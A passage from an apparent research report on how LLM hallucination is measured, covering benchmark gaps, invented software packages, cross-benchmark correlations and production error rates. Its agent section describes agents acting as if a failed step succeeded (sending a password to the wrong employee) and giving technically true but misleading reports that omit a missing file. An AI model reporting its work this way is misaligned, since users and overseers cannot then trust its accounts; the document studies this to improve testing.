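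The table sets the ChatGPT shares beside the tests that come closest to each use.

| Use | Share of ChatGPT messages | Closest tests | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | HalluHard's medical and legal questions | Advice fitted to one person's circumstances |
| Writing, mostly changes to the user's own text | 24% | Summaries, translations, biographies | Details added while editing or drafting |
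| Seeking information | 24% | SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience | Facts that change, such as prices |
| Programming | 4.2% | Checks for invented packages and functions | False accounts of what the code does |

The programming figure covers a whole year and is probably too low for language models in general. The ChatGPT data leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. Agents therefore have no row in the table, though they may account for much of the programming people now do with AI.

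Some tasks are worth testing because they make up a large share of messages, and others because errors in them can do serious harm. These are not always the same tasks. Someone who asks for ten fantasy football team names loses nothing if one is silly, but a programmer who installs a malicious package can expose a whole company. Even a small share can also amount to many messages, since ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, and 4.2% of that would be roughly 110 million.

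### Editing and drafting

About two-thirds of the writing requests that Chatterji and colleagues counted asked ChatGPT to change a text the user had supplied. Some were for summaries or translations, which researchers test often, but the most common kind was editing or critiquing a draft. Neither the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues nor SHAM-Bench, which has six tasks, includes editing. FACTS Grounding includes some requests to rewrite a document, but it excludes creative writing and anything that requires expert knowledge.

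A job applicant might ask a model to make "I ran the stockroom at a garden centre for two years" sound more professional and get back "I led the stockroom team at a garden centre for two years, reducing waste by 15%." The model has added a team and a statistic that she didn't mention. She will probably notice the 15%, but she could easily miss the team, because "led the stockroom team" reads like a polished form of "ran the stockroom".

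Only the applicant knows whether she led a team, so a grader can't look it up. If the draft is the only reference, both additions would be "unknown" under the unified definition by Liu and colleagues, and neither would count as a hallucination. Both would count under a summarisation test's rule, which fails anything the source doesn't support. The stricter rule suits this request better, but it would also penalise a model for adding "I am writing to apply for the post", which many applicants want.

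Test designers could write a set of facts about an imaginary applicant, give the model a draft containing only some of them, and show the grader all of them. The grader could then tell a false addition from a true or harmless one. It would still need to catch small changes in meaning, such as "may reduce pain" becoming "reduces pain". A single stored rewrite would be of little use as an answer key, because a draft can be improved in many ways. The designers would also have to decide what the model should do with a mistake already in the draft. Leaving a wrong date alone is faithful to the user's text, but a user who asked for a careful edit might expect the model to query it.

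A test with a single request would miss errors that carry over from one round of a conversation to the next. Anthropic reports that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, so a detail invented in the second round could remain in the final version. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produced a blog post or article had a single human prompt, which gives the user fewer chances to notice invented details.

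Some newer tests do use workplace documents. Artificial Analysis' Decision Index v2.1 uses 1,500 CVs, receipts, invoices and research papers, and scores the decisions a model makes about them and the facts it extracts. The model chooses from fixed options, which makes grading simple, but the test does not show what the model would add when writing a letter.

### Invented packages in code

A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malware under that name, an attack called slopsquatting. Nonexistent packages are among the easier coding errors to count, because a program can look up each name in the registry.

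Spracklen and colleagues provided the baseline by analyzing 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models. About half of the 39,969 prompts came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and a language model wrote the rest.

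| Model | Invented packages, as % of packages mentioned | Answers with an invented package, as % of all prompts | Prompts with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on one measure and first on the other, mainly because it produced no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, does not stand out as open models did in 2024. But the prompts have been public since January 2025, so some of these models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates too low.

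Counts of invented package names were wrong at first, even with a registry to check them against. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used package lists from 2025 and reported rates about a quarter higher. A recheck against the live registries removed 296 of the 1,394 names counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 189 of these cases the code was correct, because Python packages often have one name for installing and another for importing. Programmers install "scikit-learn", for example, but write `import sklearn`. Another 51 names belonged to packages that already existed when the model used them.

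The right answer can also change after the test. Of 2,282 invented package names, 25 had become real packages within about six months, and at least one of these contained malware. Churilov therefore judged each name by whether the package existed when the model wrote the name. A test that used the current registry would have marked the malicious package as a correct recommendation.

Most of this work covers two programming languages, Python and JavaScript, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) points out that the main earlier studies left open how models do in others. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model invented 63.1% of the packages it recommended for Rust, and a small Gemma model 53.9% for Ruby. These figures can't be compared with Churilov's because both the models and the languages differ.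 Differences between languages may not last either. Spracklen and colleagues found more invented packages in JavaScript than in Python, but Churilov found the reverse for all five models tested.

A program that uses a real package can still be wrong. Fan and colleagues also check for versions that were never released and for invented options, such as one that tells Python's `json.loads` function to ignore comments. Checking these requires the documentation for a particular version, which is harder to search than a list of names. Other mistakes can't be checked against a list. A program can use only real functions and still calculate the wrong total, and the model's explanation can describe what the code was meant to do rather than what it does.

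### Agents that report on their own work

An agent repeatedly calls software, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Some of its false statements are about the world, but others are about what it has just done or what is on the screen. A grader can't check the second kind against an encyclopedia and needs the record of the run.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which an agent had to send new passwords to several employees. It wrote to Mike Chen, then tried and failed to open a chat with Mark Johnson. The screen still showed Mike's chat, but the agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

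Hallucinations by agents are hard to reproduce, because a small difference early in a run can completely change what the agent does later. Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore ran agents in six existing test environments, looked for moments at which a hallucination was likely, and saved the record just before the next action. Every model then received the same saved record and chose one action. A judge model labelled that action faithful, hallucinated or incomplete. An action was incomplete if the agent neither invented anything nor recognised the problem.

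Among the models with complete results, all from 2024 and 2025, hallucination rates ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. These rates cover only selected trouble spots, so an agent would hallucinate on a much smaller share of its ordinary steps. The rates also varied widely by situation. When the user's goal was impossible, for instance because a form lacked the necessary field, GPT-4o hallucinated 59.3% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.7%. When a pop-up appeared, GPT-4o never hallucinated and Claude did so 15.0% of the time. A test set with more pop-ups and fewer impossible goals would narrow or reverse Claude's lead over GPT-4o.

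The results also depend on a judge that agreed with human labels on 75.6% of 160 sampled actions. That is too low to give much confidence in the five-point overall difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Freezing the record also gives a model no chance to notice and correct a wrong step.

*AgentHallu* (2026) tests whether a model can find the step that caused a hallucination in a complete agent run. GPT-5 picked the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with 11 or more. Part of this drop is expected, because longer runs have more steps to choose from. Still, a model that misses the responsible step in about three quarters of long runs is of little use for explaining why an agent failed.

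An agent can also mislead without writing anything false. Suppose it has to add up sales from 12 monthly files and one file is missing. If it reports "I added up the files in the folder, and the total is £3.1 million", both claims are true, and a grader who checks each one will pass it. But the user will take £3.1 million to be the total for the whole year. To catch this, the test's designers have to decide in advance what an honest report must mention, which is easy if they removed the file themselves but much harder if nobody planned the obstacle.

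### Languages other than English

More than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common. Tests don't yet reflect this. Alansari and Luqman compare their Arabic test, HalluScore, with ten earlier question sets, of which seven are in English, one in Chinese and two in Arabic. One of the Arabic sets covers only religious texts, and the other has 200 questions. Several multilingual collections, including some for checking claims or translations, contain little Arabic.

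Translating an English test is the cheapest way to test a model in another language, but the translated questions still reflect the interests and misconceptions of English speakers. A model that has learned to reject an American myth may still repeat an Egyptian one. For this reason, Alansari and Luqman translated only part of their set from TruthfulQA. Native speakers wrote most of the original 1,500 questions and were told to look for local myths, superstitions and little-known facts.

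People then graded 17 models' answers to the final 827 questions, about 14,000 in all. They also marked replies that answered correctly but added something invented. The graders for SimpleQA Verified mostly ignore such additions. Few teams can pay for that much grading in one language, let alone in ten. A judge model would be cheaper, but somebody would first have to check how well it grades Arabic.

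Writing new questions for each language makes error rates hard to compare. If a model gets 10% of an English set wrong and 30% of an Arabic one, the cause could be the language or harder subject matter. Asking each question in both languages would separate the two, and would show whether the model can also state in Arabic the facts it can state in English.

### Advice without one right answer

Chatterji and colleagues explain the difference between information and guidance with two requests from a runner, one for the Boston Marathon qualifying times and one for a training plan. The qualifying times are the same for everybody of a given age and gender, while a training plan has to fit the runner's goals and current fitness. A grader can check the times against a table, but no such table exists for training plans, and two good coaches might write quite different ones.

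Designers usually remove such questions. Alansari and Luqman dropped any question that was ambiguous or had no single verifiable answer, and FACTS and SimpleQA applied similar rules. These rules make the scores more reliable, but they exclude much of the most common use of ChatGPT, including most of the how-to advice that makes up 8.5% of all messages. Tutoring, which makes up about 10% of messages, is easier to test when pupils ask about settled facts, though an accurate explanation can still confuse a child.

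A training plan may include claims that can be checked, such as that a marathon is 42.2 km long, that a certain painkiller is safe before a long run, or that muscles need a given number of hours to recover. A grader could extract these claims and check them as in a biography, without judging the choice of sessions. However, this might miss the plan's worst fault. If the runner mentioned chest pain and the plan doesn't address it, the advice can be dangerous even if every claim is true. Most people would call that bad advice, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a hallucination.

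Checking even the factual part takes expertise. The postgraduates who labelled claims for HalluHard took about five minutes per claim, even though they were reading papers with definite content. A physician checking medical advice would have to weigh each claim against the circumstances of the person asking. The verdicts would also go out of date as guidelines, prices and tax rules changed, so someone would have to keep a test of financial or medical advice up to date.

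### The case for a narrow definition

Some of these omissions are deliberate. Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as output that is supported neither by what the model learned nor by the documents it received. They exclude mistakes caused by a search that returned the wrong document, by outdated or skewed training data, and by faulty reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3. They think these reflect different abilities and need separate tests. Zhang, Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents. They count clicking a button that doesn't exist as a hallucinated action, but not opening the wrong page because the software is unfamiliar.

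The practical argument for defining "hallucination" narrowly is that different errors need different remedies. If a chatbot quotes last year's passport fee because the search tool returned an old page, the developer should fix the search. Training the model to express more doubt wouldn't help, and a single error rate covering both kinds of failure would hide which one to work on. Without a narrow definition, people may also come to call every bad output a hallucination, and a "hallucination rate" would then mean no more than a failure rate.

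Researchers don't agree on which errors count as hallucinations. *AgentHallu* has separate categories for hallucinations in planning, retrieval and reasoning, so it counts some errors that Fan and colleagues exclude. The same set of runs could therefore have very different hallucination rates under the two schemes. The output also often doesn't show what caused an error. For example, a model with outdated training data might call a function that a library removed two years ago. The narrow definition doesn't count this as a hallucination, but HalluHard's coding judge could still fail the answer because it checks whether the function exists.

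The stronger objection is that a user who pays the wrong fee is just as badly off when the search tool is to blame. If hallucination tests leave out such errors, someone else has to measure them, and everyone can easily assume that someone else does. Tests of agents can satisfy both sides because the record of a run contains what each tool returned. When an agent reports the wrong fee, the record shows whether the search returned an old fee or the model misstated the current one. A test could count both errors as false statements to the user and report them separately.

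## Do results on one task predict results on another?

No developer can test a chatbot on every task that people give it, so a published error rate is most useful if it helps predict results on other tasks. When the task changes, a model's error rate may stay about the same, or the rates may change while the models' ranking stays the same. The ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but deciding how carefully to check a chatbot's work requires the error rate. The evidence comes from experiments that use the same facts in different tasks and from comparisons of the same models across several tests.

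### The same facts, asked alone and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares how 16 models answer short and long questions about the same facts. Its test, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure. For each topic, a language model wrote five short questions and one long request for the same five facts. For example, the short questions about the Punic Wars include when the first war took place and who commanded the Carthaginians in the second, while the long request asks for a discussion of the wars that covers all five points. Each model answered all six prompts separately, and a judge model marked each fact right or wrong in both the short and long answers.

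A fact matches if the model gets it right both times or wrong both times, even if the two wrong answers differ. Nearly every model matched on 73% to 78% of facts, but for every model, most of the matches were facts it got wrong both times. Most models got only 30% to 50% of the facts right in either form.

Most of the mismatches were facts that the model got right when asked about them alone and wrong in the long answer. Suppose, using round numbers within the reported ranges, that a model gets 45 of 100 facts right when asked about each alone and 40 right in long answers, and that the two results match for 75 facts. Then it gets 30 right both times, 45 wrong both times, 15 right only when asked alone, and 10 right only in long answers. Its accuracy is just five points lower in long answers, but it gets wrong a third of the facts (15 of 45) that it got right when asked directly.

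Not all of these losses are false statements, because a fact that the long answer leaves out also counts as wrong. Some may be grading errors. The judge agreed with a human on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the facts in long ones. If its mistakes were independent, a perfectly consistent model would still appear to have mismatches on about 12% of facts, roughly half the rate found. Rewording a question can also change the answer, as Ganesh and colleagues found with recognition tests. Asking each short question in two wordings would show how many mismatches come from rewording and how many may be due to the longer format.

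In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall harder. But the model that wrote the questions may have started with each topic's best-known facts, so the fifth question might be harder even when asked alone. An answer was right 57% of the time after four right answers, but 24% of the time after three wrong ones. One answer may influence the next, but a run of right answers also suggests that the topic is easy.

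To look for a cause, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues switched off components of four small Qwen models one at a time to see which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both forms, its two answers depended on more of the same components than when it got the fact right in only one. Using this overlap to predict whether the two answers would match was correct about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. A model may therefore retrieve a fact differently in a long answer, although the facts it gets right both times are probably also those it learned best. All 16 models in the main test had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, so the losses could be smaller in leading models.

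### Short questions about obscure and invented things

Fan and colleagues wanted to know whether the high error rates on HalluHard, their test of long conversations, came from models inventing things or from the difficulty of recalling obscure facts. They wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Three groups covered very obscure or made-up facts in geography, history and science. The other four covered real artworks by little-known artists, invented artworks, real papers with fewer than 50 citations, and invented papers. In these four groups, the questions about real and invented items used the same templates.

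Models gave more false answers about the obscure real items and more often declined to discuss the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training text contains some information about an obscure paper, so a guess could be right, but usually contains none about an invented title.

This is compatible with the correlation Jung and Gonen found between how often models decline invented concepts and how often they decline rare ones, because the two rates can be correlated even if models make more errors on real items. A test built on invented names might therefore rank models sensibly but underestimate how often they make false statements about obscure real things.

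Models also declined far more often on these short questions than in HalluHard's long conversations. The questions also differed in subject, so the format may not be the only reason. HalluLens found the same pattern: Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of short questions but 23% of requests for a long answer, and Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% and 9%. The long requests excluded the most obscure pages, which probably explains part of the drop. Even so, a model that often declines short questions may rarely decline requests for several paragraphs.

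### Fifteen models on documents, recall and search

Results can be compared directly across the parts of Google's FACTS suite because the same 15 models were tested on every part. The table shows the scores that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 for answering from a supplied document, answering closed-book questions, and answering with a search tool. Each model's rank is in brackets.

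| Model | Documents | Closed-book | Search | Squared difference between document and closed-book ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4) | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1) | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 (3) | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 (10) | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) | 49 |
| o3 | 36.2 (14) | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) | 100 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 (5) | 30.6 (10) | 73.2 (6) | 25 |
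| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 (12) | 51.5 (6) | 64.6 (12) | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2) | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) | 49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 (11) | 43.2 (7) | 62.4 (14) | 16 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 (6) | 29.0 (11) | 74.5 (5) | 25 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 (9) | 33.2 (8) | 65.0 (11) | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 (7) | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) | 49 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 (8) | 20.4 (13) | 66.3 (9) | 25 |
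| o4-mini | 29.3 (15) | 20.5 (12) | 66.2 (10) | 9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 (13) | 15.8 (15) | 67.3 (8) | 4 |

A Spearman correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it for documents and closed-book questions, subtract each model's two ranks and square the result. OpenAI's o3, for example, ranks 14th and 4th, a difference of 10, which gives 100. The squares for all 15 models add up to 402, and the formula for n models is:

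- Correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n³ − n) = 1 − 2,412 ÷ 3,360 = 0.28

The same calculation gives 0.23 for closed-book questions and search, and 0.04 for documents and search. A model's rank on the document test therefore barely predicts its rank on the search test.

Closed-book and document scores agree only weakly, so a buyer who relies on one could choose the wrong model for the other task. On closed-book questions, o3 scores 57.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 30.7, but on documents o3 scores 36.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9. A company that used the closed-book scores to choose a model for reading contracts would pick o3, which failed more than twice as often on documents.

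FACTS also has about 1,500 questions about images. A reply passes if it includes the essential facts on a human-written list and contradicts nothing. Scores on the image questions have a correlation of 0.54 with scores on the document tasks, 0.54 with closed-book questions and −0.10 with search, so scores correlate much more strongly for some pairs of tasks than for others.

Fifteen models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. Six of the models come from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, and models from one company may share strengths and weaknesses. Eight of the search scores lie between 62.4 and 67.9, each with a margin of error of about two points, so their order is partly due to chance, which alone would tend to weaken the correlations.

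The questions and scoring also differ between parts. The filter on the closed-book questions may have lowered some of the 15 models' scores more than others. Vague replies fail the document test, and "I don't know" earns no credit in the closed-book score.

The choice of measure can change the correlation greatly. When seven of the models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast) are ranked by correct closed-book answers, the correlation with document results is 0.25. When they are ranked by fewest false closed-book answers, it is 0.82. GPT-5 mini moves from sixth to first because it declines about two-thirds of the questions. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and for search the same change lowers the correlation from 0.64 to 0.43. But document and closed-book results probably disagree partly because the number of correct closed-book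 answers measures how much a model knows, while the document score mostly measures whether it makes unsupported statements.

The best model depended on the task in March 2026. According to The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 scored highest on the document test (76.2%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on search (85.6%) and on closed-book questions (78.9%).

### Tests that agree better

Bang and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.59 between the two HalluLens tests that use invented names. This measure compares the 13 models in pairs, of which there are 78. A correlation of 0.59 means that the same model did better on both tests in 62 pairs, and the order was reversed in 16. But both tests consist of requests to describe things that don't exist, so the correlation is between two versions of one task.

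Scores on the different HalluLens tasks are better evidence. The tasks measure the share of attempted short answers that were wrong, the share of claims in long answers that were supported, and how often models treated invented things as real. The Spearman correlation between model rankings is 0.62 for short and long answers, 0.62 for short answers and invented things, and 0.48 for long answers and invented things. All three are higher than the correlations between the document, closed-book and search tasks in FACTS, but they are also imprecise because they are based on 13 models.

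This correlation also depends on the measure. When models are ranked by the share of short questions they answer correctly, the correlation with the invented-name tests falls from 0.62 to 0.05, so a model that knows more does not necessarily invent less. Llama 3.1 8B ranks last on correct answers, with 9%, because it declines so many questions, but it is second best at not describing invented things.

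*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated new factual questions from Wikipedia and compared its ranking of models with the ranking on aiXamine, an existing testing platform. The two rankings agreed on the order of 77.9% of 190 pairs of models, where chance would give 50%. This is good evidence that a ranking based on short factual questions holds when the questions change, but it doesn't show that the ranking holds on a different task.

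Even tasks that use short questions can give different results if they test different things. Results on the new questions had a Kendall correlation of 0.70 with results on SimpleQA and 0.65 with those on TriviaQA, both of which test recall, but only 0.29 with those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that shares its name with a hallucination detector, makes a broader comparison. Its 9,448 items fall into four groups, each meant to isolate one cause of failure. In the first, the model has probably learned something false, outdated or conflicting. In the second, it probably lacks the necessary facts because the subject is fictional, private or too recent. The other two test reasoning and instruction following.

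Among 24 models, those with lower published error rates on false or conflicting knowledge also tended to have lower error rates in reasoning (Spearman correlation 0.68). Error rates on false or conflicting knowledge correlated less strongly with those on missing knowledge (0.46) and following instructions (0.26). Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest errors in reasoning and in following instructions but ranked 19th on missing knowledge. Wu and colleagues call all four rates hallucination rates, although an answer can break an instruction, such as a word limit, without containing anything false.

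General ability probably explains much of the agreement in these studies. HalluLens and PRISM include both small open models and leading ones, and a much stronger model tends to do better on almost any test. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* offers a more specific explanation for the link it found between writing accurately and spotting errors: both depend on remembered facts. The FACTS models are all commercial and mostly strong, so differences in how companies trained them may matter more. If so, tests will agree least on comparisons between good models, where buyers most want guidance.

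According to Fan and colleagues, HALoGEN, a 2025 set of tests by Ravichander and others, found that larger models generally hallucinated less on tasks that called for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks that called for a refusal. In HalluLens, for example, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 got 68% of the short answers it attempted wrong, compared with 76% for the 9-billion version, but both treated about 40% of invented things as real instead of declining to answer.

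### GPT-5 at 1% and at 72%

Two tests of long answers can produce very different error rates for the same family of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes two main versions, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Without web access, gpt-5-main had hallucination rates of 0.8% and 1.3% on the two parts of LongFact, and gpt-5-thinking had rates of 1.1% and 1.4%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. On HalluHard, GPT-5's average rate was 71.8% without reasoning and 64.8% with it.

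The gap widens if we leave out HalluHard's coding questions so that both tests count claims. GPT-5's average across law, research and medicine was 78.9% without reasoning and 72.7% with it.

The subjects explain some of the difference. LongFact asks about well-documented subjects, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from little-cited papers. OpenAI also tested its models on FActScore's biographies, which include obscure people. Without web access, the rate on these biographies was 6.9% for gpt-5-main, 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2% for o3, compared with 5.9% and 7.9% for o3 on LongFact's two question sets. With web access, o3's rates on all three sets were between 4.5% and 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Most of the difference between o3's rates without web access therefore probably came from gaps in what the model could recall.

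Changing the topic can multiply an error rate several times, but GPT-5's error rates on biographies are still far below its rate on HalluHard. HalluHard's citation rule probably explains more of the gap than the topic does, because a true statement with the wrong reference counts as an error on HalluHard but can count as correct on LongFact, which doesn't require sources.

In another test, on scientific literature reviews, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong when citing from memory, without internet access, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*. HalluHard's three-turn conversations may also add to the gap.

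These results don't show exactly how much each difference contributes. To find out, researchers could give a model HalluHard's opening questions and LongFact's prompts, each with and without the citation rule, and check all the answers in the same way. The subjects would be the main cause if the rate on HalluHard's questions stayed near 70% without citations, while a drop close to LongFact's rate would mean the citation rule was the main cause.

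Until someone runs that experiment, it is safest to apply each figure only to requests like those in its test. The 1% is a reasonable guide for a user who wants an overview of a well-known subject without references. A student who asks the same model, with no web access, for an account of a specialised research question with references should expect a rate much closer to HalluHard's.

### Training that helps on one task

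If a single tendency caused most hallucinations, training that reduced them on one task should also reduce them on others. Wu and colleagues compared an untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with one trained to follow instructions and one trained on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The table gives the three models' error rates.

| Type of error | Original model | Trained to follow instructions | Trained on mathematics |
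|---|---|---|---|
| False or conflicting knowledge | 43.2% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Following instructions | 35.3% | 33.8% | 61.9% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0% | 95.2% | 89.1% |

Training on mathematics reduced the rate of mathematical errors by about six points but raised the other three error rates by 18 to 27 points. Training to follow instructions slightly improved results on knowledge and instructions but did not improve them on mathematics.

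The experiment used one small model and one narrow set of training examples. A model trained only on mathematics may start to treat every request as a mathematics problem. The higher rates may therefore reflect a general loss of ability as much as a greater tendency to invent facts. Companies normally mix many kinds of training data, partly to avoid such losses. The results still show that an improvement on one type of error can hide a larger decline on another.

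Two releases of Llama suggest that when a model declines fewer short questions, it can also treat invented things as real more often, with little change in the accuracy of its long answers. Llama 3.3 70B is a later model of the same size as Llama 3.1 70B. In Bang and colleagues' tests, it declined 20% of the short questions, down from 52%. It answered 40% correctly, up from 30%, but its false answers rose more, from about 18% of all questions to 40%. It also treated invented things as real 41% of the time, up from 24%. The share of supported claims in its long answers barely changed, at 52% compared with 54%. The releases may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled training experiment.

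Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't consistently make it more or less likely to decline a question. On Fan and colleagues' 350 short questions, reasoning made GPT-5.2 decline more often, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often. Training reduced false answers in the TruthRL experiments, but these covered only short questions. To claim that such training reduces hallucination in general, a developer would also have to test it on long answers, tasks with supplied documents, and conversations, and check that the model still answers questions it can answer correctly.

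### Whether one average score is justified

The overall FACTS score is the plain average of the document, closed-book, search and image scores. Cheng and colleagues use it to make comparison easier, but they consider analyzing the four parts separately the most complete way to read the results. The average has some practical value because a developer can't reach the top by improving on one task and neglecting the others. Many readers also want a single figure, and without an average they would choose one part arbitrarily.

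The overall score weights each part equally, but closed-book scores affect it much more than search scores because they range from 15.8 to 76.4, while search scores range only from 60.0 to 83.8. The overall ranking therefore mostly reflects which models recall the most facts. Its correlation is 0.92 with the closed-book ranking, 0.52 with the document ranking and 0.37 with the search ranking.

Models with similar averages can also have opposite strengths. The overall scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are close, at 52.0 and 50.4. Suppose four-fifths of a law firm's requests involve supplied documents and one-fifth are closed-book questions. With those weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 62.1 and o3 scores 40.4. If the proportions are reversed, o3 scores 52.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 38.5.

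Averaging can hide agreement between tests. Deniz and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between aiXamine's overall safety ranking of models and the ranking on their newly generated safety prompts. The aiXamine score combined seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two that check their output for harmful language. The average of the seven refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.67 with the ranking on the new prompts. A hallucination score that combines a test of false statements with a test of recall could have the same problem.

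An average is easiest to defend as an index for a stated purpose, with each task weighted by how much of that work a user expects to give the model. The consumer price index, for example, weights the prices of bread and rent by what households spend on them, without assuming that the two prices rise together. The equal weights in FACTS aren't based on a comparable record of use. Readers could treat the average as a measure of one underlying tendency to hallucinate only if its parts agreed much more closely than the document, closed-book and search scores did for these 15 models.

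## Errors observed in systems in public use

A random sample of the requests people send to a chatbot weights each task by how often it comes up, so nobody has to choose weights when averaging error rates across tasks. Developers can draw such samples from their own records. Outsiders mostly have to write their own questions, which gives an error rate only for those questions, or collect mistakes that somebody has noticed, which gives no error rate.

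### Error rates on ChatGPT requests

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested four models with web search enabled, on prompts it described as representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A judge model with web access extracted the factual claims from each reply and looked for errors. OpenAI reported the share of claims with a minor or major error, and the share of replies with at least one major error. The table shows these rates, from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, beside two benchmark results for the same models without search.

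| Model | Wrong claims, ChatGPT requests | Replies with a major error, ChatGPT requests | Wrong answers, SimpleQA | Wrong claims, FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% | 6.9% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% | 5.6% |

The first two columns have similar values for gpt-5-thinking but measure different things. The model's replies contained an average of 7.2 correct claims, so an error rate of 4.5% means about one wrong claim for every three replies. Fewer than one reply in 20 had a major error, so most of the mistakes were probably minor.

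People who checked a set of claims agreed with the judge model on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, so the rates are rough. Comparisons between the models are more reliable, because the same judge graded all four. The judge also can't look up private facts, so it could easily miss errors that a model introduces while editing a user's text.

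The four models rank in nearly the same order on SimpleQA as on ChatGPT requests. Only gpt-5-main and o3 change places, and they are one point apart on SimpleQA. But SimpleQA is a poor guide to how much the models' error rates differ on those requests. gpt-5-thinking's error rate is 13% lower than o3's on SimpleQA and 65% lower on ChatGPT requests.

Results on the biographies match those on ChatGPT requests less closely. GPT-4o made fewer errors than gpt-5-main on biographies but about a third more on ChatGPT requests. o3's error rate was more than four times GPT-4o's on biographies but almost the same on ChatGPT requests. Search probably accounts for much of o3's improvement on ChatGPT requests, as it did on the biographies.

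Search doesn't explain every gap between the benchmarks and real use. OpenAI reports that, with search on, gpt-5-thinking got between 0.7% and 1.0% of claims wrong on the biographies and the two LongFact question sets, compared with 4.5% on ChatGPT requests. o3's error rate was also more than twice as high on ChatGPT requests as on any of the three benchmarks. The benchmarks mostly concern subjects that the web covers well, and real users also ask about other things. The grading may have differed too. For the benchmarks, OpenAI used o3 as the judge and let it mark a claim as "unsure", but the system card doesn't name the judge for ChatGPT requests.

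### One model at under 1% and at 36%

The gap between results on real requests and results on benchmarks is widest for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, and sorted some of them into five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news. With search on, the model's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five.

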